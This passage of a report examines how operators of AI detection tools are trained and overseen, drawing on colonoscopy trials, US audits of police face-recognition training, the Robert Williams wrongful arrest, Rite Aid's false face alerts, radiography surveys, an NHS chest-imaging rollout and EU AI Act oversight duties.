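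Whether such a clinic gains overall depends on the size of the software's benefit. Suppose the software raises detection by eight percentage points when it is on, as in the pooled trials, and lowers it by six points when it is off, as in Poland. Detection then improves overall if the software is on in more than 43% of examinations. But if Budzyń and colleagues are right that the unaided groups in those trials had already lost skill, and that loss was also six points, the true benefit is only two points, and the software would have to be on in more than 75% of examinations. At the Polish centres, detection with the software was lower than it had been before the software arrived, so on those figures alone no amount of use would produce a gain. These calculations count all adenomas equally, although the extra ones found with the software may be mostly tiny.

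Doctors lose the software they are used to when it breaks down, when their hospital stops using it, or when they move to a hospital that has no software or a different program. Zhou's hospital tried a detection program for three months and stopped using it after finding adenomas in 40.1% of patients examined with it and 41.8% of those examined without it. After a breakdown, staff must immediately rely on whatever unaided skill they still have, and those who trained with the software may never have done the whole task alone.

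Operators' unaided skill matters even when the software is working, because they use that skill to judge its output. Knowing where a program is weak helps an operator only if they do better than the program on those images, as in the earlier calculation about overriding.

In colonoscopy, the software also depends on the endoscopist for its images, because it can mark only what the camera shows. Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current devices do not warn endoscopists when they have failed to expose part of the lining or are withdrawing the tube too quickly. The software can partly compensate if endoscopists come to look less carefully at the screen, but it cannot mark a polyp hidden behind a fold of the bowel if they stop looking there.

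## Audits and incident investigations of systems in use

The colonoscopy studies could use the records that clinics keep of every examination. Researchers have few comparable records for the police officers and shop guards who use face recognition, so much of the evidence comes from audits and from investigations of cases that went wrong. An audit can establish who took a course, and an investigation can reconstruct one mistake in detail.

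### Training at seven federal agencies

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven law enforcement agencies that used commercial or non-profit face search services between October 2019 and March 2022. These services compare an investigator's photograph with a collection that may hold billions of others. All seven agencies began using the services without requiring training in face recognition. The six that could supply figures made about 63,000 searches, about 60,000 of them while they had no training requirement. A few of the people who made those 60,000 searches had taken optional courses, so not all of the searches were by untrained staff.

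According to FBI records, only 10 of the 196 employees who had used a service called Clearview AI had completed the bureau's 24-hour course on comparing faces. FBI officials had told the bureau's AI ethics council that staff in one unit had to take the course, and the council approved the unit's use of Clearview AI partly for that reason. In fact, the course was not required, and officials had told the staff only that taking it was good practice.

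Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), required training from March 2021. Over the following year, 15 of its 106 users ran searches before completing it. They made 569 of the 2,689 searches, an average of about 38 each, compared with 23 for trained users. The official who opened the accounts was supposed to ask for proof of training first, and the agency did not know that anyone had run searches without it.

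Headquarters at three other agencies did not know about roughly 7,700 searches because staff had made them through free trial accounts. The agencies could not have applied a training requirement to these users without first identifying them. The US Marshals Service, by contrast, cut its active accounts from 103 to three. The three account holders have taken the supplier's course, and everyone else must send images to them. This makes training easy to enforce and gives each operator more practice, though practice alone did not seem to help the passport officers described earlier.

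GAO made five recommendations about training and has since closed all of them as implemented. Its GAO follow-up page describes what each agency did.

| Agency | What GAO asked for | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Require training for staff who use face recognition services | Issued a policy in December 2023 that requires it and ties the content to guidance from a scientific working group |
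| FBI | Tell the ethics council and the privacy unit whether training is compulsory | Had both of them review the new policy |
| ICE | Check regularly that users have completed the training | Set up a process in June 2024 that gives accounts only to trained staff, with a yearly review |
| Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | Find out how many staff use the services, and how often | Let its two services expire and told staff to stop using them |
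| CBP | Assess whether training would help those staff | Created an online course for anyone who plans to use such a service |

Three recommendations about privacy were still open when GAO last updated their status, two for the Department of Justice (January 2026) and one for the Department of Homeland Security (June 2025).

When GAO closes a recommendation, it accepts that the agency now has a rule or a process. The follow-up does not include a new count of trained FBI users or a measure of how well they compare faces. GAO also did not judge whether the courses were good enough, because the United States has no national training standards for face recognition. Completing a course is weak evidence of better decisions, since short courses in face comparison did not improve accuracy when researchers tested them.

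ICE staff must log every search and its result, so the agency could have learned a little more from its mistake by comparing how often the leads of the 91 trained and 15 untrained users turned out to be right. However, the two groups may have had different kinds of cases, and someone would have had to establish the true identity of the person in each probe image. It would be simpler to give all users the same candidate lists, with known answers, before and after the course.

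### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in October 2018. He had not been there. Police held him for 30 hours, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reported that the city later paid him $300,000. The people who handled the facial recognition search gave sworn testimony in the lawsuit, so readers can trace how the error passed from one person to the next.

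In March 2019, Detroit police sent three stills from the shop's camera to an examiner at the Michigan State Police, whose account is in the ACLU's *Deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). She chose one and cropped other people out of it. Two algorithms then searched a state database of driving licence photographs and mugshots, and each returned 243 faces ranked by similarity. Williams's licence photograph was ninth on one list, and he did not appear on the other. A search of the FBI's database returned nothing.

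The examiner had more training than most operators in this report. She had taken courses in comparing facial features from the FBI and a private company, and in-house training, each only once. She usually worked down the list comparing eyes, nose, mouth, ears and facial hair, and checked about 25 faces if the probe image was clear and up to 150 if it was poor. She found similarities between Williams and the probe image in the nose, lips, facial hair and ear position. She testified that her task was to find a "viable candidate" for the police to look into, not to identify anybody.

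Such similarities are weak evidence in a list of faces chosen for their resemblance. A difference that age, lighting or camera angle cannot explain is more informative. The lawyer asked the examiner only about similarities, so her testimony doesn't show which differences she considered.

The examiner knew that Williams was missing from the second list but did nothing with that information, and no protocol required her to. Suppose that, with a blurred image, the right person appears on an algorithm's list 80% of the time, while a lookalike from the first list also appears on the second 40% of the time. Williams's absence from the second list would then have multiplied the odds that he was the right person by 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. The true figures may be quite different, but an examiner who has two lists should have a rule for when they disagree. She also ignored the similarity scores displayed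 directly below each photograph.

A colleague then reviewed the lead and agreed with it, but she had received only the report with the chosen photograph, not the two lists or the examiner's notes. She could judge whether the two faces looked alike, but she could not notice a better candidate further down or see that one algorithm had left Williams out. She also knew the examiner's answer before she looked. In the labelling experiment, knowing an answer in advance made volunteers more inclined to see a match. A second reading would be more independent if the reviewer received the whole list with no face marked.

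### What the detective knew

The next operator was the detective who received the lead. Williams's lawyers hired Perry Tarrant, a former assistant chief of police, to assess the investigation. Tarrant (2023) wrote in *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* that the detective had been in the post for five weeks when he got the case in May 2019, and had received no training as a detective or in face recognition.

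The lead report warned that a face search result was not grounds for an arrest, and he understood that he had to investigate further. But he believed that the lead entitled him to put Williams's photograph in a lineup, and that a witness picking Williams would then give police probable cause, the level of evidence they need for an arrest in the US.

The flaw in this plan is harder to see than the one the report warned about. A witness who guesses among six photographs will pick an innocent suspect about one time in six. But if software found the suspect by searching a statewide database for faces like the thief's, he will probably resemble the thief more than the other five people do, and the witness is much more likely to pick him. The lineup then mostly repeats the software's result, though it looks like separate evidence. The detective would not have learned this from a general warning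 that face recognition makes mistakes.

The actual lineup was worse. The shop's employees did not want to take part, so the detective showed the six photographs to an investigator from the shop's security company, who had seen the theft only on video. She compared the photographs with a still from the video while the detective was in the room, and she knew that a face search had already found a suspect. In effect, she repeated the examiner's task with the same footage and no reported training in it.

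A supplementary state police report rated the probe image as poor and recorded that only one list had included Williams, but it never reached the detective because the state police did not send such reports to the forces that requested searches. Tarrant speaks of one list out of three, although the FBI search had returned no faces. The state police could have solved the problem by attaching the report. Tarrant faults the detective for not asking, but a new detective who has never heard of candidate lists is unlikely to ask about them.

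Detroit's analysts also had gaps in their knowledge. One testified that he did not know what the similarity score meant. A manager had to ask the state police about an image that had scored 663, and they explained that the score was a rating out of 1,000. A reader could easily mistake 663 for a 66% chance that the person was the right one. In another case, a sergeant asked how accurate a match was, and an analyst told him to say that the man was in the top-scoring row. A short course could correct errors like these.

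Other failures had little to do with the software. The security investigator had complained that the case was not moving, and a lieutenant assigned it even though she knew that no eyewitness was available and that it was unusual to rely on someone who had not seen the crime. The detective says he telephoned the prosecutor's office and got permission, but he does not remember mentioning that the woman had not been in the shop. His warrant request did not make this clear either.

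Nobody interviewed Williams before the arrest. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed on his behalf, alleges that he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and that detectives took no statements from people who had been in the shop. About ten months passed between the face search and the arrest, so lack of time cannot explain the missing interviews. Even a detective who had never used face recognition would have needed to check a suspect's whereabouts.

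Tarrant, whom Williams's side paid, calls the lack of training a direct cause of the arrest. This seems right for the lineup, because the detective misunderstood what it could prove. It fits the lieutenant less well, since she recognised the problem and let the case go ahead. Training did not protect the examiner either. The detective still said in his deposition that he had acted appropriately, so an ordinary course might not have changed his practice.

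### What Detroit changed

The settlement is attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The city admitted no liability, but the court can enforce the terms for four years. The table lists the main changes alongside the failures they address.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | What Detroit now requires |
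|---|---|---|
| Police ran a face search for a shoplifter, using a poor still | Policy | Searches only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion, with an image of suitable quality |
| The reviewer saw only the chosen photograph | Procedure | Approval of the lead by a second examiner and a supervisor |
| The detective did not learn how weak the lead was | Communication | A report that lists the weaknesses of the probe image and the dates of the candidate's photographs |
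| The lead went straight to a lineup | Knowledge | Reliable independent evidence against the suspect before any photo lineup |
| Someone who had not seen the thief picked the photograph, with the detective present | Knowledge and supervision | Lineups only for people who saw the suspect in person, run by an officer who does not know which photograph is the suspect's |
| Nobody checked where Williams had been | Investigation | Evidence beyond the lead and the lineup before an arrest, and written approval from two commanders |

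Detroit must also train its officers in the limits of face searches. The first rule in the table would have prevented this arrest even without that training, because police could not have run the search for a shoplifting case. Most of the other rules also depend less on the individual operator's judgement. An officer who relies on a lead and a lineup now faces review by a supervisor and two commanders, and the department treats any violation as major misconduct.

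The new procedure has some of the old weaknesses. A second examiner must corroborate the lead, but the directive does not require them to work through the list without knowing the first examiner's choice. The report to the detective must disclose how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database, but it need not disclose the candidate's rank or whether another algorithm left the candidate out. The settlement binds Detroit but not the state police, whose examiner and reviewer both accepted the wrong face.

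In another Detroit case, police arrested a 27-year-old man in July 2019 on suspicion of snatching a phone and jailed him for more than two days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. A detective had searched with a distorted still that did not clearly show the culprit's face. Skill in comparing faces cannot recover detail that an image lacks, so this operator needed to be able to recognise an unusable image and stop. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every known wrongful arrest of this type in Detroit to lineups based on face search leads. If that is correct, Detroit probably needed a rule about lineups more urgently than a better course on how the software works.

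### Match alerts in Rite Aid's shops

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used software that compared customers' faces with images of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When the software found a match, it alerted staff in the shop. An employee who receives such an alert has to decide how to respond before the customer leaves, whereas a detective can take months over a lead.

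The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Rite Aid in 2023 over its use of an image recognition system. It alleged that the company had not adequately trained the employees who operated the system or told them that the system could raise false alerts. It also alleged that Rite Aid had failed to keep low-quality images out of the system, which made false alerts more likely. These allegations were not proven at trial, but they describe what happened in the shops in unusual detail.

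In one incident, the software matched a Black woman to an image that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". According to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, a law firm's summary of the complaint, employees called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised that the alert was false. They could have caught this error without training in facial anatomy by comparing the stored image with the customer before acting. In another shop, an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

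Rite Aid's instructions made such a check less likely. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC says the company continued to tell employees to act on alerts, even though it had no good reason to think any given alert was accurate. An employee who doubted an alert would have had to put their own judgement ahead of the company's instructions. Training employees to question alerts has limited value if their employer tells them to treat the alerts as correct.

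Employees also could not see the clearest sign that the software was at fault, because noticing it required comparing alerts from different shops. CBS News reported that over five days, the software raised more than 900 alerts for a single person in more than 130 shops between New York and Seattle, far more than anyone could have visited in that time. But an average shop received only about seven of these alerts, or one or two a day, and an employee there could reasonably have thought that a persistent thief lived nearby.

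The company had switched to a system that could collect this information through a button for reporting a "bad match". It told employees to use the button, but the FTC says it did not make sure they did or keep accurate records of what happened after alerts. It lost the chance to find out which images and shops produced most of the false alerts. A trainer would have needed the same records to prepare onboarding.

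Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition* reported that the agency banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. This prevents further false alerts in its shops, but because the remedy was a ban rather than better training, the case cannot show whether trained staff with reliable records would have handled the system well.

### Why incidents cannot give error rates

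An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of occasions on which one could have happened. GAO counted roughly 63,000 searches but not how many pointed to the wrong person. The Detroit lawsuits identify people whom police wrongly arrested, without giving the number of searches the police made. Dividing the wrongful arrests by GAO's search count would not give a meaningful rate, because the figures come from different agencies, services and years.

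Even with complete records, the error rate depends on whether it is calculated per search, per lead or per arrest. Suppose a police force makes 10,000 searches, which produce 2,000 leads and 200 arrests, and two of those arrests are of the wrong person. The force could truthfully report an error in 0.02% of searches, 0.1% of leads or 1% of arrests, but only the last figure is relevant to a person under arrest.

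The software's errors are also different from the operator's. Manatt's summary of the complaint mentions more than 1,000 alerts for one person at Rite Aid, nearly 5% of all alerts in a period that ended in July 2020, which implies a total of somewhat more than 20,000. Even if almost all of those 1,000 alerts were false, employees made a commission error only when they acted on a false one. If they dismissed most of the false alerts, they did well despite bad software, but nobody can tell whether this happened without a record of what they did after each alert.

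Known incidents are not a fair sample of errors either. The man in the phone case was jailed six months before Williams was, but the ACLU describes Williams's arrest as the first such case to become public. To bring a case, a person has to learn that software was involved, be able to show that it was wrong, and usually find a lawyer. If a guard only follows a customer around a shop, the customer may never learn that software was the reason.

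Omission errors are even less likely to appear in a list of incidents. If a search fails to return the thief, or an operator rejects the right face, the investigation ends without a suspect and nobody has an obvious reason to complain about the software. The list therefore consists almost entirely of false matches. An organisation that based its training on it might teach operators to reject more matches without finding out how many correct ones they were now rejecting.

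For the same reason, incidents cannot show how much the lack of training contributes. Other untrained detectives may have used leads and lineups in the same way and arrested the right person, and those cases do not lead to lawsuits about face recognition. To estimate the effect of training, an investigator would need the outcomes for both trained and untrained operators, including the cases that ended well.

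The Detroit settlement comes somewhat closer to such a record. It requires an audit of every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a face search lead. Auditors must determine whether police had independent evidence, and notify the prosecutor if police had none. The audit can show how often detectives acted on a lead without such evidence, as they did in Williams's case. But it does not measure how often examiners chose the wrong face, because a suspect can be innocent despite other evidence or guilty without it, and because the audit excludes leads that police dropped. Detroit's weekly reports to its police oversight board will give the number of searches and leads, but not how many leads were correct.

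An organisation could estimate its error rate by drawing a random sample of its searches, including those that produced no lead, and having someone establish the truth in each case as far as possible. The sample would have to be large. If an auditor follows up 300 leads and finds that none pointed to the wrong person, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. This follows from a common rule of thumb, in which the upper limit at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of cases. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take 3,000 leads without an error. Few police forces have that many, and often nobody ever finds out who was in the picture. A force could instead slip test images of known people into the examiners' ordinary queue, as airports do with pictures of weapons, and count how often examiners accept a wrong face or reject the right one.

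## What staff say they need, and what observers see at work

Auditors and courts usually look at training after something has gone wrong. Researchers can ask operators beforehand what they want to know, and watch them at work. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in an experiment, such as a course that staff have no time to attend. But these methods are a poor way to measure the quality of operators' decisions, because operators never hear about many of their own errors. The studies in this section all come from health care, so they don't show what baggage screeners or police officers would ask for.

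### Questions before first use

In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a program's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted information on the program's known strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and its "subjective point-of-view". They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for second opinions. For instance, a pathologist may know that one colleague tends to call borderline samples cancer and another benign, and can allow for that.

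A program can also lean toward false alarms or toward misses, depending on its threshold and on whose diagnoses its developers used as the right answers. New users could learn which way it leans from a few plain figures and some borderline examples. But information about the design objective can make people less careful, as it seems to have done with several radiologists in the aneurysm experiment, who worried little about misses. A trainer who tells staff that a program rarely misses anything should therefore also show them some of its misses.

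A follow-up, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021), described how such materials affected pathologists' strategies when they used an assistant in a study. People who read the materials apparently act on them, though a new strategy can be worse than the old one. The trial with road images more firmly supports teaching operators about a program's failures, because it measured accuracy.

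Operators' needs may also change as they gain experience. In AIhub's *AI can help doctors work faster but trust is crucial* (2022), Martin Lindvall says that most pathologists using an interactive program ignored its suggestions at first, then used them more as they gained confidence. Lindvall regards the pathologist's control over the program as a safety barrier. But if confidence grows because the suggestions are usually right, pathologists will be least wary after a long run of good ones. A second training session on the program's failures, some months after the first, might therefore help more than a longer introduction.

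### Nurses with a camera

Interviews can miss problems that are obvious to someone watching the work. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that screened people with diabetes for eye disease. The visits took place over eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Google's researchers were studying their own company's software, which gave them good access but also an interest in the result.

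The nurses photographed the back of the eye. Under the existing routine, a nurse assessed the photographs first and an ophthalmologist reviewed them later. Beede and colleagues found that nurses differed in how well they could assess the images, although most said they felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present. Asking the nurses only how comfortable they felt would not have revealed these differences.

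Poor photographs, slow internet connections and other difficulties in the clinics affected both the software's performance and the nurses' work. A nurse working in these conditions has to know how to get a usable photograph, when to take another, and what to tell a patient if no result arrives. Radiologists seldom have to deal with any of this, and a lesson on how the model works would not cover it.

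*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study in Thailand's national screening programme that ended in March 2020, supports the emphasis on image quality. The software was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) needed a referral, for reasons including unreadable photographs and poor vision as well as signs of disease. Staff had to explain these referrals, and a patient with an unreadable photograph needs a different explanation from one with a damaged retina. Specialists checked every image, so the study doesn't show how well nurses and software would have done without them.

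### How many have had any training

Surveys consistently find that most imaging staff have had little or no teaching about AI. *R-AI-diographers* (Walsh, Stogiannos and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 322 radiographers and radiography students in the UK between June and August 2023. Radiographers take X-rays and other scans, and some also report on them. Of the respondents, 70.8% had no formal AI education or training, and the group named such education as the top priority for preparing them to work with AI. However, 56.8% had never used AI as far as they knew, so many were guessing what they would need.

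Li and colleagues collected results from other surveys.

| Who answered | Result |
|---|---|
| 270 French radiologists | 73.3% had received too little information about AI |
| 155 Turkish radiology residents | 84.5% had no formal AI training |
| European radiographers | 8% had been taught about AI before they qualified |
| Diagnostic radiographers in the UK | 57% felt inadequately trained to implement AI |
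| An international group from 25 countries | 10.3% had formal AI training |
| Swiss medical-imaging professionals | 68% felt unprepared to implement AI; 88% said no specific training was available |

Li and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of these figures, because the samples and response rates differ. The questions also differ. Some ask for a fact, such as whether someone has taken a course. Others ask whether people feel prepared, and those who don't may be less skilled than their colleagues or just more modest. Some questions also have little to do with the job. In the Turkish survey, 90.3% of residents had no programming knowledge, but they don't need it to judge an alarm.

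Staff seem willing to learn. Among the French radiologists, 94.4% would consider a general course on AI, though saying so in a survey doesn't commit them to taking one. In a small study of radiography graduates, *Investigating the Potential of Generative AI Clinical Case-Based Simulations on Radiography Education*, half were interested in lectures or in-house training. Li and colleagues also mention a survey of radiography students who wanted practical experience and training in human oversight.

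People choose whether to answer such surveys, and this can distort the results more than a small sample does. Walsh and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and a conference, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation or what share of them responded. With a random sample of 322 people, the figure of 70.8% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But if only half of all radiographers lacked training, and those who did were twice as likely to respond as the others, two-thirds of the respondents would be untrained. The distortion could also go the other way if the survey mainly attracted people who were interested in AI and had already taken courses.

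A high response rate reduces this problem. *AI Integration in Medical Imaging Education*, a survey of 200 students with a 72.5% response rate, found that they generally had a strong understanding of how AI fits into their education. But the survey measured awareness and knowledge, and a student who knows that hospitals use software to find tumours may still be unable to find one the software missed.

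Attitudes are an even weaker guide to skill. The Europe-wide results of Walsh's survey, also published under the title *R-AI-diographers*, cover 2,206 radiographers in 37 countries. Those with some AI education were more optimistic about AI, averaging 2.15 against 1.89 for the rest. The courses may have made them optimistic, or optimists may have been more likely to take courses. Optimism also rose with hands-on experience, but the correlation was only 0.047, so experience explained about 0.2% of the variation in optimism. An optimistic radiographer may also be more likely to accept a wrong result from the AI.

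### Super users and missing hours

The best recent account of how staff prepare comes from English hospitals. In 2023, NHS England set aside £21 million for software that reads chest X-rays and CT scans at 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. Two publications report on the early stages: *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) and *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026). The researchers carried out 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents. NHS England had expected the software to be running by December 2023, but only 24 trusts were using it by November 2024, and 43 by June 2025.

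The trusts belong to regional imaging networks, and most networks in the study planned to train a few "super users" who would then teach their colleagues. The supplier's staff led the super users' sessions and demonstrated the software on the hospital's own system. They showed how it highlighted parts of a scan, how a bar displayed the software's confidence, and how readers should record whether they agreed. They also stressed that readers had to finish their own assessment before looking at the software's result, and that the human reading took precedence.

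These sessions seem to have explained the software's limits mainly by telling staff that it may support a decision but not make one. The pathologists in *Hello AI* wanted to know which cases a program gets wrong, but Ramsay and colleagues mention no teaching about typical errors. Some staff were dissatisfied with the training. They had hoped for more hands-on demonstrations and for cases to practise on, and some still lacked confidence afterwards because they felt they did not understand enough.

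Passing on training through super users is cheap, and a colleague knows the department better than a supplier does. But some of the content is likely to get lost. If a super user takes in 80% of a session and colleagues take in 80% of what the super user teaches, the colleagues learn 64% of the session. Super users also can't teach colleagues about the program's failures if the supplier never showed them any.

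Time was another obstacle. Ramsay and colleagues found that super users had no protected time for the role and that trusts had no additional money for training. One radiographer had heard about an online training package but had not yet had time to look for it. Some staff were still untrained when the researchers finished collecting data in October 2024, partly because trusts preferred to train people shortly before switching the software on so that they would remember more. However, this leaves anyone who misses a session little time to catch up.

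Some trusts used IT systems that let only trained staff use the software. One site could not do this because its diagnostic system did not control access for individual users, so managers decided to keep a training log. They realised that a log would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

The rule that readers must form their own view first may also be hard to follow. Eight of the ten networks in the study planned to use the software to prioritise scans, and one sorted them into "critical", "high" and "standard". A radiologist who opens a scan marked "critical" already knows that the software found something serious, and one who reaches the bottom of the list may assume that the remaining scans are normal. The experiment by Pesapane's team suggested that even an independent first reading may give little protection.

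Senior clinicians in some networks asked who would be accountable if a condition was missed, but they did not get an answer in the training. This matters for patients too, because fear of legal trouble can lead readers to follow up alarms they doubt. A hospital could settle much of this with a written policy on what readers should do and record when they disagree with the software.

The evaluation took place too early to show how staff behave once the software is routine. Most interviewees had not used it yet, so nobody could check whether they read the scan first. The researchers also spoke to only a few people at each trust, mostly those closely involved in the project, and acknowledge they may have missed less favourable views. The few staff who had used the software found it easy to use, but it could still mislead them.

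### What staff ask for and where they go wrong

People can ask for help only with problems they know about. A radiologist notices an unfamiliar display or an unexplained score, but usually never learns about a tumour that both they and the software missed, so it is unsurprising that staff ask for general courses and demonstrations. In the British mammography experiment, however, the cancers that readers missed more often with the software were those it had not marked. Of the requests described here, only the pathologists' question about known limits comes close to this problem, and nobody asked for practice at searching unmarked images.

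Knowing what a particular program is designed to detect would help more with that search than an explanation of how neural networks work. In the NHS rollout, nine of the ten networks wanted software to identify signs of cancer, five wanted it to find misplaced feeding or breathing tubes, and three wanted it to identify fractures. Six networks had chosen the same supplier, so a radiographer who moves between hospitals might see a familiar display and assume that an unflagged image shows no fracture, even though the program at the new hospital does not check for fractures.

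General courses are popular, but the physicians in Pakistan were still vulnerable to wrong advice after taking one. Staff also ask for practice cases, which are more promising because they resemble the training that helped people in the spacecraft and road-image experiments. As in those experiments, some of the cases must be ones the software gets wrong, and a hospital may struggle to find them. Suppliers hold data on the accuracy of their programs and sometimes share it. Ramsay and colleagues suggest following up scans on which the reader and the software disagreed, but hospitals find it difficult to record disagreements during live use. Even a complete list would leave out the tumours that both missed, which come to light only when a patient returns with a later diagnosis.

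An employer can use a survey to find out whether staff have time for training and understand the display. To find weaknesses that staff don't know they have, the employer would have to test them on scans with known answers, with and without the software.

### People the surveys miss

Many people who work with these systems never interpret an image, and few of them appear in the studies. Of the 322 respondents to Walsh's survey, 22 were radiology managers and none were assistant practitioners, who work in a support role below qualified radiographers. Two of the people interviewed in the NHS evaluation were administrative staff.

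Technicians and assistants, like the nurses in Thailand, affect the software's results through the quality of the images they take. They need to know which image faults make the output unreliable, and they need permission to retake a faulty image.

Operators have to work with the decisions managers make. Some members of the NHS panels that chose the software lacked confidence in their knowledge of AI and their ability to tell the suppliers' bids apart. Ramsay and colleagues also expect trusts to adjust the threshold for abnormal findings during the first months to control the demand for follow-up scans. If a manager raises the threshold, an X-ray without a flag will be less reassuring than before. The manager has to understand this and tell the staff who read the X-rays on the day of the change.

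Receptionists may have to answer patients' questions about the software. Two of the ten networks did not plan to tell patients about it, but patients can find out from their own records. Receptionists should be able to tell patients that a member of staff still makes the decision, and who to ask for details, but they don't need to understand the technology.

In one network, all clinical staff who reviewed scans could see the software's results, including nurse practitioners and doctors outside radiology. These two groups may have to act at night before a radiologist has read the scan, and they are less able than radiologists to check a flag against the image.

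Other people receive an alert without seeing any image. A shop guard who hears over the radio that a known thief has come in cannot compare the faces, so training in face comparison would not help at that moment. The guard needs to know how often such messages are wrong, and whom to ask for the photograph before approaching the customer.

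## What law and professional bodies require, and how organisations train

The AI Act, an EU law of 2024, sets duties according to how much harm an AI system could do. If a shop in the EU installs face recognition after 2 December 2027, and data protection law allows it to, two trained people will have to confirm a match before guards can stop a customer because of it. The Act also covers training, but it leaves most of the detail to employers and professional bodies.

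### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act places its duties on organisations. The provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, such as a hospital or a police force, uses it. The Act calls these organisations "operators", rather than the radiologist or guard, whom it describes as someone "to whom human oversight is assigned".

The current text of *Article 14*, published online by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the person overseeing the system to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret the output correctly. That person must also be able to stop the system, and to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

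This list resembles the skills described at the start, but it leaves out an important one, the ability to read the image unaided. Being aware of automation bias is also a modest goal, since the spacecraft experiments suggest that a warning alone does little.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital could use the word "competence" to justify testing how well staff read images without the software, but neither article specifies a number of hours or a pass mark. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when somebody understands a system's limits well enough. An inspector can ask for a course certificate much more easily than check whether a radiologist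 notices tumours the software hasn't marked.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* amendment (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The new start dates depend on the type of system.

| Setting | How the Act treats the software | Start of the high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Face searches by police, face alerts in shops | On the Act's own list of high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
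| Most software that reads medical scans | High-risk because of medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Explosives detectors at airports | Left mainly to aviation security law | Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly |

Systems on the market before these dates are subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private clinic that buys a program in July 2028 could therefore use it for years without having to comply with Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

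For medical software, the amendment also allows the Commission to limit certain duties where product law already gives equal protection. These include duties under Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign trained people even if the manufacturer had fewer obligations to help them.

### Two people for a face match

Under the two-person rule in Article 14, the deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The rule applies to live cameras and to later searches like the one in the Williams case.

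How much this helps depends on whether "separately" means that the second person doesn't know the first person's answer. Suppose each person wrongly accepts 10% of lookalikes and correctly accepts 90% of true matches. If they judge independently, both will accept only 1% of lookalikes. But if the second person knows that the first said yes, and therefore accepts half of the lookalikes passed on, 5% get through. The Michigan reviewer worked roughly this way. Independent checking also misses more true matches than one person would, because both people accept only 81% of them.

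The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force may therefore need only one person to confirm a match before questioning a suspect, while a shop may need two before asking a customer to leave.

Police must obtain authorisation for a targeted search of recorded images, either in advance or within 48 hours, with some exceptions. They must also document each use and report every year. These records would at least show how many searches police make, a figure missing from most accounts of wrongful arrests.

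### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

Article 4, the general rule on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and is not limited to high-risk systems. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The amendment, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026, weakened this requirement. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what staff already know and where they will use the system. They do not have to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual.

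Lawmakers said they made this change because a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the result as a binding obligation of means. An employer must do something, but it doesn't break the rule merely because an employee learns little. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

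The National Law Review reported that, before the amendment, the Commission had said supervision and enforcement of Article 4 would begin on 3 August 2026. The general duty therefore takes effect well before the more specific ones. Until at least December 2027, an employer can meet its training duties under the Act with a general course, even though such courses have the weakest evidence behind them. According to Cabral (2025), most staff need a general understanding of the systems around them, while a person who oversees a high-risk system needs specialised knowledge of it.

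### What regulators advise

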